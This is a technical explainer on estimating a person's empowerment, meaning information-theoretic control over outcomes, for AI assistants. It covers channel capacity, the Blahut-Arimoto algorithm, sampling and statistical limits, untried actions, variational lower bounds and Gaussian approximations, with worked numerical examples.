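# Estimating human empowerment in realistic environments, and deciding whose actions count

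## What empowerment measures and what an estimate of it needs

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what happens next. It is expressed in bits and is zero for an agent whose choices make no difference. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it as a rule of thumb for artificial creatures with no particular task, which should go where many different futures are within reach, or "keep your options open". Later researchers applied the measure to someone else's options. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), credit Salge and Polani (2017) with proposing it for robots that work with people, and several groups have since trained assistants to raise a person's empowerment. Here, an assistant is an AI system or robot whose designers choose its behaviour for its effect on the person's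 control.

Any such assistant needs a numerical measure of how much control the person has. Counting the person's available actions is not enough. Klyubin and his co-authors point out that a hundred different actions give no control if they all lead to the same outcome. An action also gives little control if its outcome is different every time. A usable measure has to account for both problems, and information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for noisy telegraph and telephone lines, has the tools for it.

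### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a choice among four equally likely squares has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after an observer learns X. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

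I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

It gives the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about the other.

A channel is a rule that assigns to every input x the probabilities p(y|x) of the possible outputs. How much information gets through depends on both the channel and how often the sender uses each input. For example, a sender who always transmits the same symbol conveys no information, even over a noiseless channel. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities achieves, so it depends only on the channel.

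Klyubin and his co-authors took the agent's action as the input and what follows as the output. With s for the current state of the world, A for the action and S′ for the later state, the empowerment of an agent in s is

E(s) = max over p(a|s) of I(A; S′ | s).

The maximum is taken over every probability distribution over the agent's actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the maximising behaviour as a device for scoring the state, not as a model of what the human will do. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) interprets empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability. The formula for mutual information supports this reading, because H(S′) is large when many outcomes are possible and H(S′|A) is small when the choice of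 action determines which of them occurs.

### Three small cases

A person on a grid has four moves, each certain to lead to a different square. If the person chooses the moves equally often, the outcome has an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing the move removes all of that uncertainty. The person's empowerment is therefore 2 bits.

If walls block two of the moves, both leave the person in place. The four actions then lead to only three outcomes, and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. This figure is the maximum over how often the person tries each move. A person who still tried all four equally often would stay put half the time, and the mutual information would be 1.5 bits. To reach 1.58, the two blocked moves together must be tried a third of the time, and each of the other moves a third of the time. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show that in a world without chance,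 empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach.

Randomness in the outcomes of actions can lower empowerment. Suppose a two-way switch turns a lamp on or off but does the opposite of what the person intends 10% of the time. With both positions equally likely, the lamp's state has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the position still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so empowerment is 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for a switch that always works. At a misfire rate of 50%, empowerment is zero, although the person still has two actions and the lamp still has two states.

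The result also depends on the "given s" in the formula. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, consider an agent on an infinite grid with four reliable moves. If the agent knows its position, it has 2 bits of empowerment. If it has no idea where it is, it cannot predict which coordinates any move will produce, so the empowerment computed without that knowledge is zero. In general, merging several states before computing the capacity gives a result no higher than the average of the capacities computed for each state. An estimator that works from a crude description of a person's situation can therefore understate the person's control.

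### Sequences of actions and the horizon

Most control takes more than one action. The usual extension treats a sequence of n actions as the input and the state n steps later as the output. On an open grid where the agent may also stand still, Klyubin and his co-authors find an n-step empowerment of log₂(2n² + 2n + 1): 2.32 bits for one step, 3.70 for two and 5.93 for five. The horizon, which is how far ahead the outcomes lie, need not be a fixed number of steps. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a state a random number of steps ahead. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how quickly the probability falls as that number grows. At γ = 0.9, the average is about ten steps.

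Empowerment over a sequence of n actions depends on whether the agent can respond to what happens along the way. In an open-loop calculation, the agent fixes all n actions in advance. In a closed-loop calculation, later actions can depend on what has happened so far. An open-loop calculation can miss all of the agent's control. Suppose a lamp has two buttons, one for on and one for off, a coin toss decides which is which, and the person can read the labels only after reaching the wall. If the person commits to a button in advance, the lamp ends up lit half the time whichever button they choose, so open-loop empowerment over the lamp is 0 bits. If they can read the labels first, they can reliably make the lamp lit or dark, so closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

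Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the closed-loop form because the human in their model watches the state while acting. Closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment, because an agent that can react could also follow a fixed plan. Earlier work mostly used fixed plans because they make both the computation and the theory much simpler. Salge and colleagues suspected in 2013 that the difference would be small for most scenarios, though they also cite an example by Philippe Capdepuy in which feedback raises empowerment. The closed-loop form describes people more accurately, and in unpredictable environments an open-loop value is best treated as a lower bound.

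### A person, an assistant and a shared state

Researchers study assistance in a setting where two agents, a human and an assistant, share one world. At each step the human takes an action a_H and the assistant takes an action a_R. These actions and the current state s determine the probabilities of the next state, P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R). The state includes everything relevant about both agents. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this setting to programming, where the state is the text of the program so far. The assistant, a language model, proposes a continuation, and the programmer either accepts or rejects it and keeps typing, or declares the program finished.

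Only the human's actions count as input to the channel. To compute the human's empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold the assistant's way of behaving fixed, written π_R, and average over what it would do:

p(s′ | s, a_H) = Σ π_R(a_R | s) P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), summed over a_R.

The assistant is thus part of the environment through which the human acts, so changing the assistant changes the channel. On the grid with two blocked moves, the human's empowerment is 1.58 bits if the assistant does nothing and 2 bits if it clears both obstacles before the human's next move.

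This calculation does not use the person's goals, which is the main reason people propose empowerment as an objective. The standard alternative is for the assistant to infer those goals from the person's behaviour and then pursue them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that people act in ways that serve their own goals poorly, may not know those goals, and change their minds, and that an assistant optimising a slightly wrong version of the goals can do real harm. Ellis and colleagues add a complaint familiar to programmers, that coding assistants start out helpful and then write large blocks of code based on a wrong assumption. An assistant trained on empowerment should finish the predictable part and stop where the person has a decision to make.

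Because empowerment leaves out goals, it counts every bit of control equally, whether or not the thing controlled matters. This limitation was clear from the start. A companion paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment*, describes a creature that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if flashing in the dark is of no use.

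### What people could do and what they in fact do

An estimator rarely has the chance to watch someone try everything. What it has is a record of ordinary behaviour, and this is one reason *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces the maximum with a quantity it calls effective empowerment: the mutual information between the person's actions and later states under the way the person and the assistant actually behave. The training objective adds this up over time with later moments discounted,

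E_eff = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(a_H at time t; later state | state at time t),

so the assistant gains by steering towards situations in which the person's actions will carry weight, as well as by helping at the current step.

A person in a building with two unlocked doors to different streets has an empowerment of 1 bit, because they can choose either street, but their effective empowerment depends on how they use the doors. If they always leave by the left door, it is zero, because their action never varies. If they take the right door one day in ten, it is 0.47 bits. It would also be zero if the right door were locked, so effective empowerment alone can't be used to tell a habit from a locked door.

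Effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment when both use the same channel, outcomes and horizon, because empowerment is the maximum over all candidate behaviours, including the actual one. The size of the gap depends on the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random one-step situations with eight actions and five possible outcomes. Each outcome was a goal the human might hold, and the human always chose the best action for the goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and effective empowerment averaged 0.497 bits, or 85% of it. Yet when the researchers compared situations in sets of 50, the same situation scored highest on both measures in only 57.8% of the sets. They note that their simulation favours agreement because every outcome in it is one the human might want.

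That 0.497 depends on pooling the human's goals. If four office workers each walk straight to a different desk, an analyst who pools their records sees four equally frequent moves and computes 2 bits, while one who separates the records by worker finds no variation within any of them and computes zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that when each goal leads to a fixed way of acting, all the information that actions carry into the outcome is information about which goal the person had. Effective empowerment computed from logs therefore depends partly on how the analyst grouped the data.

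Logged data can also make correlation look like influence. People put up umbrellas when the sky is dark, and wet streets follow, so umbrellas and wet streets share information even though umbrellas don't cause rain. Klyubin and his co-authors stress that mutual information is symmetric and does not measure causation, whereas capacity presupposes complete control over the input. Including the sky in the state removes the problem in this example. If the recorded state omits something that affects both the action and the outcome, the estimate will include influence the person does not have.

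### Four choices behind every estimate

To interpret an estimate of someone's empowerment, readers need to know whose actions and which outcomes count, the time horizon, and how everyone else is assumed to act.

Deciding whose actions count seems trivial for one person on a grid, but it is less so in a code editor. Ellis and colleagues define the programmer's action as the decision to accept or reject a proposed block of code, together with the next piece of text the programmer types. They attribute the block itself to the assistant. If an analyst instead treated an accepted block as the programmer's own writing, the set of human actions would be vastly larger, and the score probably would be too.

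The choice of outcomes can change the result just as much. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box that the agent can push on their open grid and computed five-step empowerment twice. When the outcome was only the agent's position, the value was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box. Including the box's position raised the value to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. Their companion paper gives the everyday example of turning a page with the left or right hand, which is the same act if only the visible page counts but two different acts if the feel of the hand also counts. They chose to count what the agent perceives. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit with a "sensor", a matrix that selects the components of the future state the agent seeks to control. Assistance research often uses the whole shared state, which is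 convenient but includes much that the person may never notice.

The horizon affects how states rank as well as their empowerment values. In a ten-by-ten maze, Klyubin and his co-authors found one-step values between 1 and 2.32 bits and ten-step values between 4.50 and 6.41 bits. A one-step value depends only on the walls around the current cell, so a corridor that leads to a dead end has the same value as one that opens onto the rest of the maze. A longer horizon gives them different values. Values for different horizons are not comparable, since a longer window allows more information through.

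Empowerment also depends on what other people do. The switch that misfires 10% of the time could instead be a perfect switch in a shared flat, where a flatmate reverses it one evening in ten. The channel from the person's hand to the lamp would be identical, so the value would still be 0.53 bits. If the flatmate reversed it on a random half of evenings, the value would be zero, and if the flatmate were away it would be 1 bit, even though the wiring and the person's available actions would be the same. Anyone estimating empowerment therefore has to assume some behaviour for everyone whose actions affect the outcome, including the assistant. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accordingly include the assistant's policy in their symbol for the human's empowerment.

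## Why exact computation fails outside small environments

Once an analyst has specified whose actions and which outcomes count, the time horizon, and how everyone else behaves, the empowerment formula has a single correct value. In a small world with known rules, a computer can find it almost at once. Larger settings can present three problems. There may be too many action sequences to process, too few observations to measure how much information the actions carry about outcomes, or no observations of what would follow from actions the person never takes. Faster hardware helps only with the first problem, and a longer record of the same behaviour helps only with the second.

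### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Channel capacity usually has no closed formula. The standard way to compute it is an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It starts from a guess at how often the agent uses each action, then repeatedly moves probability towards the actions whose outcomes differ most from the average.

Take an agent with two actions and two possible later states. Action 0 always leads to state 0. Action 1 leads to state 1 half the time and to state 0 the other half.

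1. Start by using both actions equally often, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5.
2. Work out how often each state then occurs. State 0 has probability 0.75 and state 1 has 0.25.
3. Score each action by how far its own outcomes depart from those averages: d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)]. Action 0 scores log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. Action 1 scores ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.208 bits. The average score, weighted by use, is the mutual information: 0.311 bits.
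4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. They become 0.536 and 0.464.

The algorithm then returns to step 2. The second round gives 0.317 bits and lowers the share of action 1 to 0.441, and the third gives 0.320 bits and a share of 0.426. The share is 0.401 after ten updates and settles at 0.4, where the mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.322 bits. Action 1's share is below half because half of its uses produce the same state as action 0.

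According to *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis, 2024), the algorithm has reached the optimum when every action in use has a score equal to the capacity and no unused action has a higher score. In the example, both actions end at 0.322 bits. Before that point, the highest score in any round is an upper limit on the capacity. The first round already places the capacity between 0.311 and 0.415 bits.

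Skipping the maximisation and assuming equal use of actions can badly underestimate empowerment, even though the gain from 0.311 to 0.322 is small. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) give an example in which 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. The agent can choose between two outcomes, so it has 1 bit of empowerment, but equal use of the actions gives only about 0.08 bits. Longer horizons make the error worse. In their three-state example, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon from one step to five, while the figure for equal use falls from 1 bit to 0.19. This happens because most of the longer action sequences lead into a state the agent can't escape, and equal use gives them the same weight as the others.

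### The growth of action sequences

Each round of the algorithm takes computation roughly proportional to the number of actions times the number of outcomes, and when the horizon is longer than one step, every sequence of actions counts as a separate action. The number of rounds is rarely the obstacle. Fasoulakis and colleagues prove that for m actions and a small fixed error ε, the algorithm needs on the order of log(log m / ε) rounds, which barely grows as actions are added.

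Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a standard test problem in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid. The problem has 500 states and six actions, so there are 216 sequences of three actions. Empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It was generally higher in the centre of the grid than in the corners, and rose near a waiting passenger, where the taxi had another way to change its environment.

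At 20 steps, the same six actions make 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, sequences. A computer that processed a billion of them per second would need 42 days to go through them all for one starting state. The number of sequences is far larger for language. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 make about 10⁹⁴ sequences.

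These figures are for open-loop plans. A closed-loop plan must specify an action for every possible history of observations. With six actions, five steps and one yes-or-no observation after each step, there are 7,776 fixed sequences but about 10²⁴ closed-loop plans.

Empowerment can be easy to calculate even when there are many possible sequences. If the outcome is the text on the page and every sequence of 20 tokens produces a different text, the writer's empowerment is 20 × log₂ 50,000, or 312 bits, and no algorithm is needed. The calculation becomes difficult when the outcome is what the text does, such as whether a program runs or how a colleague replies. Many sequences then lead to the same result, and the analyst can determine which ones only with a model of the environment.

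### Sampling outcomes and sampling sequences

When the later state is a continuous quantity such as a position or a speed, the sums in the algorithm become integrals. Jung and colleagues estimate these integrals with the Monte Carlo method, by averaging over random draws. For each action sequence, they draw possible outcomes from a model of the environment and divide each outcome's likelihood under that sequence by its average likelihood over all sequences. The sequence's score is the mean of the logarithms of these ratios.

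Sampling avoids listing every outcome, but it still requires every action sequence. It also compares every sampled outcome with every sequence, so the computation per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. With six actions, going from three steps to five multiplies that computation by about 1,300. The method also needs a model that gives the probability of any given outcome. Many simulators can't provide this because they only produce sample outcomes.

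The experiments therefore used short horizons, typically three or five steps. To look several steps ahead, the researchers fed the average prediction for each step into the next. This tends to understate the uncertainty, which makes outcomes look more controllable than they are, but the researchers judged the error negligible over so few steps. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) considered the whole procedure too computationally demanding for a robot to run while it acts.

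Salge and colleagues instead reduced the number of sequences, a method they call sparse sampling. In their 2014 experiments, an agent in a world of movable blocks chose among 12 actions at each step, so there were about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ possible 15-step sequences. They simulated 1,000 random sequences, counted the different locations where the agent ended up and took the logarithm of that count.

The method assumes a deterministic world, where one run of an action sequence shows where it always leads. In a random world, the method would count differences caused by chance as control. Suppose each of four actions sends the agent to a square chosen at random from a million. Running each action once would almost certainly end on four different squares, so the method would estimate 2 bits of empowerment even though the agent has no control over where it lands.

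Even in a deterministic world, sparse sampling misses outcomes that few sequences reach. If a random sequence ends in state s with probability p(s), the expected number of states found after m samples is approximately

|S| − Σ (1 − p(s))ᵐ,

where |S| is the number of states within reach. One of the test cases has ten such states, so the true empowerment is 3.3 bits. One state receives 91% of random sequences and the other nine receive 1% each. After 100 samples, the formula predicts 6.7 states found, or 2.7 bits.

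Salge and colleagues consider this bias partly useful because it makes their agent prefer outcomes it can reach by several routes, so losing one route matters less. The bias is a bigger problem when measuring a person's control, because skilled action consists largely of sequences that random sampling would almost never produce. For example, if one four-digit code opens a safe, 1,000 random codes have only about a 10% chance of including it, but the owner can open the safe at will.

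Later methods avoid listing every action sequence by learning lower bounds on empowerment with neural networks, treating the environment as a Gaussian channel, or measuring the spread of simulated outcomes instead.

### Continuous worlds and the choice of resolution

Continuous outcomes make empowerment hard to define as well as hard to compute. In a continuous world without chance, two different actions usually lead to two different states, even if the states are nearly identical. Every action then counts as distinct, and empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of actions almost everywhere, whether or not the differences matter. If the actions are continuous too, empowerment can be infinite. Jung and colleagues avoid this by adding a little random noise to their deterministic simulations. They interpret the noise as the limited precision of the agent's actions or sensors.

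The analyst chooses the amount of noise, and the result depends on that choice. For example, one control panel might have a single slider that travels a metre, and another might have two independent sliders that travel three centimetres each. A person can set any slider exactly, and the analyst decides how far apart two positions must be to count as different. The empowerment in bits is then roughly as follows.

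| Resolution | One slider of 1 m | Two sliders of 3 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 mm | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 0.1 mm | 13.3 | 16.5 |

Each tenfold increase in resolution adds 3.3 bits to the first panel's score and 6.6 bits to the second's, because the second panel has two quantities to set. The resolution therefore determines which panel appears to give more control, and which one an assistant would choose if it relied on this score.

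Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) note in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* that the capacity of a continuous channel is unknown except in a few special cases. Their main example is a linear channel with Gaussian noise, but the formula for its capacity takes the noise level as an input, so someone still has to choose that level. When estimating a person's control, it is more defensible to base the choice on the differences that the person can notice or has a use for than on whatever noise keeps a simulator's numbers finite.

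### What a limited number of observations can guarantee

Suppose an analyst has N recorded pairs of actions and outcomes, all from comparable starting states, and wants a lower bound that the true mutual information almost certainly equals or exceeds. McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that no method can guarantee a large lower bound without assumptions about the data.

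Their theorem covers any method whose guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever the true probabilities are. Suppose the method gives a valid lower bound at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. Then, with 50 or more samples, at least 96% of the time its answer will be no higher than

2 ln N + 5.

This figure is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the ceiling is 27 bits for a thousand samples and 47 bits for a million.

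The proof relies on items too rare to appear twice. If a log contains 1,000 typed passages, no two of them alike, the writer could have been choosing among 2¹⁰⁰ passages or among only ten million, since 1,000 random draws from ten million items contain a repeat only about 5% of the time. In the second case, the choices have an entropy of 23 bits, and the mutual information between the choices and anything else can't exceed that. A bound that is safe in both cases has to stay at or below 23 bits for nearly all such logs. McAllester and Stratos build a similar counterpart for any distribution with many rare items by keeping the most common items and spreading the remaining probability over a limited pool. They also identify an error in the proof behind MINE, a neural estimator from 2018, whose developers had claimed that far fewer samples were enough.

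*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) adapts the argument to an estimator that has n samples from each of the two distributions it compares, and puts the ceiling at log n. The required number of samples therefore doubles with each additional bit of mutual information, and guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ samples. Even under the looser ceiling of McAllester and Stratos, it would take more than 9 × 10¹³, far more than any record of one person's behaviour contains.

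A guaranteed figure is therefore least informative for people with many bits of control. With a million observations, an analyst could certify at most about 47 bits for the writer who has 312 bits over the next 20 tokens, and the same limit would apply to a writer with 60 bits. A reasonable number of trials is still enough to certify a modest claim, such as that a light switch gives someone at least half a bit. But people seldom return to exactly the same state, so even a modest claim usually depends on pooling situations that the analyst believes to be alike.

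The theorem limits what a method can guarantee, but an estimate without a guarantee may still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating two entropies separately with fitted probability models and subtracting one from the other. Their estimator returned 104 nats for pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables whose true mutual information was 106 nats. Contrastive predictive coding, which learns to pick the true pair out of a set of mismatched ones, returned 4.85 nats. This is the highest value it can return with 128 samples per training step, because its estimate can't exceed the natural logarithm of that number.

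This success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tuned every estimator's settings against the known answer, which nobody has for a real person. Their estimator's output also isn't guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the true mutual information. It gave −2.4 bits for pairs of news articles shuffled to make them unrelated, although mutual information can't be negative.

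Assumptions can restore a guarantee, but it may require many samples. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives intervals for cases where both variables have finitely many possible values, known in advance. The number of samples required grows with the number of possible values of one variable multiplied by the number for the other. For four actions and ten outcomes, a product of 40, the worst-case formula requires about 2.5 million observations to estimate the mutual information to within 0.1 bits with 95% confidence. The taxi's 216 sequences and 500 states give a product of 108,000.

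### Actions that the person never takes

If the number of possible outcomes were finite, collecting more observations would eventually solve the statistical problem. But capacity depends on the outcome probabilities of every available action, and we still could not learn the effects of actions the person never took, because a log doesn't contain them.

If the person in the two-action example has always chosen action 0, and it has always led to state 0, the log fits several possible worlds equally well. Empowerment is zero if action 1 also always leads to state 0, 0.322 bits if action 1 behaves as in the original example, and 1 bit if action 1 always leads to state 1. Statisticians would call empowerment unidentified here, because even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

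A log can still put bounds on empowerment. Extra actions never reduce capacity, because the maximisation can give them zero probability, so the recorded actions set a minimum and the number of available actions sets a maximum. If someone has used only two of four possible moves, and each of those two reliably leads to its own square, their empowerment is between 1 and 2 bits. These bounds assume that the recorded state includes everything that influences both the choice of action and its result. For someone writing text, the recorded actions are such a small share of the possible ones that the range is too wide to be useful.

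Experiments could fill the gap if the person tried the missing actions. Jung and colleagues' simulated agent learns this way, starting with no knowledge of its environment and improving its model as it acts. An assistant can't put a person through the same process. Some untried actions are harmful, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and others change the situation so that the next trial begins from a different state.

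Some researchers make up for missing data with an assumption about behaviour. In *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels*, Tavakoli, Nguyen and Bose (2026) study an observer who sees a channel's outputs but not its inputs. In one example, two channels produce identical output frequencies because their senders use the inputs in different proportions. The probabilities they list give capacities of 0.45 bits for one channel and 0.03 bits for the other.

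Their remedy is to assume that the sender chooses inputs to maximise the mutual information. Under that assumption, their algorithms recovered both the channel and the input frequencies in simulations. People have no general reason to make their everyday actions as informative as possible, so the assumption fits them poorly. Even when the assumption holds, the observer can't work out the capacity of the misfiring lamp switch from the outputs, because a sender who uses both positions equally will have the lamp lit half the time at any misfire rate.

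The other option is to know or assume the dynamics, meaning the rules by which actions change the state. A game or simulator supplies these rules, so the analyst can test any action from any state without involving the person. Salge and colleagues point out that a model of the dynamics only has to cover what the agent's possible actions would cause from its current state. Outside a simulator, the analyst has to learn that model from data. Jung and colleagues train a separate predictor for each action, using only the occasions when the agent took it. To predict the action's effect in states where the agent never took it, they assume that similar states respond in similar ways.

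A wrong assumption of this kind produces a wrong estimate of control. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent may treat a region it has barely explored as if it were random, and so underestimate its empowerment there. An assistant that made the same mistake would undervalue options the person had not used yet.

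## Lower bounds learned by neural networks, and Gaussian approximations

If an observer can see what happened and work out which action caused it, the action made a recognisable difference. Neural networks can learn from recorded examples to guess the action from the outcome. In 2003, David Barber and Felix Agakov published a way to turn the quality of such guesses into a lower bound on mutual information, and several methods for estimating empowerment build on it. Other methods approximate the environment as a simple noisy channel whose capacity has a known formula.

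### The Barber-Agakov bound

Mutual information is symmetric, so it equals the uncertainty about the action minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the outcome:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s) = H(A | s) + E[log₂ p(a | s, s′)].

Here E is the average over actions and outcomes, and p(a | s, s′) is the true probability that the agent took action a, given that the world went from s to s′. That probability is hard to compute because it depends on every other action that could have led to s′. Barber and Agakov replace it with a learned model q(a | s, s′), the decoder:

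I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(a | s, s′)].

Subtracting the right-hand side from the true value leaves

gap = E[log₂ p(a | s, s′) − log₂ q(a | s, s′)].

For any one outcome, this average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the actions and the decoder's. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The gap is therefore this divergence averaged over outcomes, and it is zero when the decoder is perfect.

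The lamp switch that misfires 10% of the time has a mutual information of 0.53 bits when both positions are equally likely. A decoder that assigns the correct probability, 90%, to the position that matches the lamp gives a bound equal to the full 0.53 bits. One that assigns 70% gives a bound of 0.36 bits, and an overconfident one that assigns 99% gives 0.32. At 99.99%, the bound is −0.33 bits because each misfire lowers the decoder's score so much.

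Mohamed and Rezende (2015) point out in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the analyst can estimate the bound by observing outcomes, without a formula for the environment or a calculation of how probable those outcomes were. However, the inequality holds for the exact average, and an estimate from a limited sample can exceed the true value, particularly if it reuses the examples that trained the decoder. The statistical limits on guaranteed bounds still apply.

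Empowerment also requires a maximum over behaviour, so these methods train a source, which is the distribution they sample actions from to make the estimate. A poor source lowers the estimate further.

### Fixed action sequences

Mohamed and Rezende applied the bound to sequences of five actions. Their system learns from the agent's own interaction with the environment, using an image from before each sequence, an image from after it, and the actions in between. One neural network compresses the images, and the decoder predicts the five actions one at a time. Other networks learn the source and a function that directly estimates the empowerment of any state. Training alternates between the decoder and the source, much as Blahut-Arimoto alternates between outcome frequencies and action probabilities. They also limit the entropy of the source, because it can otherwise grow indefinitely in some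 continuous models.

They compared the learned values with exact ones in rooms of at most 400 states. Both were highest at the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room and near the doors in a two-room layout. For the two-room layout, the correlation was 1.00 and R², another measure of agreement, was 0.90. These figures are consistent with learned values that rank the locations almost perfectly but are slightly off in size, which doesn't matter to an agent that only looks for the highest value.

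The researchers couldn't compute exact empowerment in larger worlds, so they could only judge the estimate by the agent's behaviour. In a maze filling with lava, the agent built a wall that held the lava back. In a pair of rooms with a locked door, estimated empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In a physics simulation, the agent learned to escape a predator. The estimate was good enough to guide these choices, but such tests can't measure its error in bits.

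### Plans that react

An agent that commits to five actions in advance can't respond to surprises. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) replaced the fixed sequence with an option, a way of behaving that chooses each action after seeing the current state. The input to the channel is the option's label, and the decoder predicts the label from where the agent ends up. With 30 equally likely options, the agent's reward at the end of an episode is log₂ 30 + log₂ q, where q is the probability the decoder assigns to the correct label. The reward is highest, at about 4.9 bits, when q = 1. The agent therefore learns options that end in places the decoder can tell apart. In a small grid world, it learned options that reached different places even though the environment sometimes pushed it in a random direction.

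Another of their grids shows how much reacting can matter. A narrow corridor opens onto a square whose cells alternate like those of a chessboard. Only left and right are safe on one colour, and only up and down on the other. Any other action sends the agent to a trap that is hard to leave. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that follows a fixed sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on. The researchers computed exact open-loop values for horizons of one to six steps, and those inside the square were low and fell as the horizon grew, so the corridor ranked highest. An agent that observes its position can cross the square safely, and its empowerment there grows with the square of the plan's length. The open-loop value is still a lower bound here, but an agent that relied on it would wrongly choose the corridor.

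The version with labelled options worked with a small set of options and linear functions, but it failed with neural networks until the researchers held the reward fixed while the policy learned, and vice versa. They then built a version without labels, in which the decoder predicts each action from the history so far and the final observation. In one test with a known answer, the agent saw a pair of handwritten digits and could raise or lower either one, and the environment picked a random image of the new digit. There are 3.6 billion possible pairs of images, but the agent can control only which of the 100 pairs of digits appears. The method estimated empowerment at 4.6 nats, which corresponds to 99.5 distinguishable outcomes.

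In a noisy four-room grid with 25-step plans, the same method gave the reacting agent the equivalent of 45.9 reachable states, compared with 4.7 for an agent using fixed sequences, though the true gap may be different. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) showed that the reward in the version without labels is biased when the environment is random, so training can settle on a suboptimal solution.

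### Learning the dynamics first

The methods above learn directly from experience. A model of the dynamics can also predict the outcomes of untried actions, and the training procedure can use it to calculate how a small change in an action would change the outcome. In 2015, Karl and colleagues used a pendulum with known physics, assumed Gaussian outcomes and computed the divergences in the capacity formula analytically, without the Barber-Agakov bound. They left learning the dynamics model to future work.

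Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues did that work two years later in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017). They combined the Barber-Agakov bound with a dynamics model that the system can learn from recorded observations and controls. They trained the decoder and the source together with a separate policy that moves the agent towards states with high estimated empowerment. The pendulum's physics were again known, and the policy learned to swing it upright. For the other tasks, the system learned the dynamics from data. A ball in a box moved to the centre, where no wall could block its movement, and a simulated two-legged robot learned to balance.

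With four balls in the box, each ball kept away from the walls but moved closer to the others. Each ball observed its position, its velocity and 40 distance readings, and those readings change more when another ball is near. The balls therefore moved together partly because the distance readings counted as part of the outcome.

With a learned model, the bound also becomes a lower bound on empowerment in the model, which may differ from empowerment in the real environment. If the model has wrongly learned that the misfiring lamp switch always works, the bound can reach 1 bit, although the real switch gives only 0.53 bits. Such errors are more likely with images. Das, Karl and colleagues (2019), in *β-DVBF*, found that the type of model used in the 2017 experiments predicted well from low-dimensional data but not from high-dimensional observations, and they changed its training to compensate.

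### Gaussian channels and water-filling

*Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) proposes learning a compact representation of the dynamics from images. If the dynamics in that representation are close to linear, an analyst can calculate the capacity instead of bounding it. The approximation treats the later state as

s′ ≈ G(s) · a + noise,

where a is the whole action sequence written as a list of numbers, and the matrix G(s) describes how strongly each action affects each part of the outcome from state s. A standard decomposition splits G into independent directions, each with a gain σᵢ. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the capacity is

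E(s) = max of ½ Σ log₂(1 + σᵢ² pᵢ), with Σ pᵢ ≤ P.

Here pᵢ is the variance of the actions in direction i, and P is a limit on the sum of these variances. Without that limit, the agent could make its actions arbitrarily strong relative to the noise, and the capacity would be infinite.

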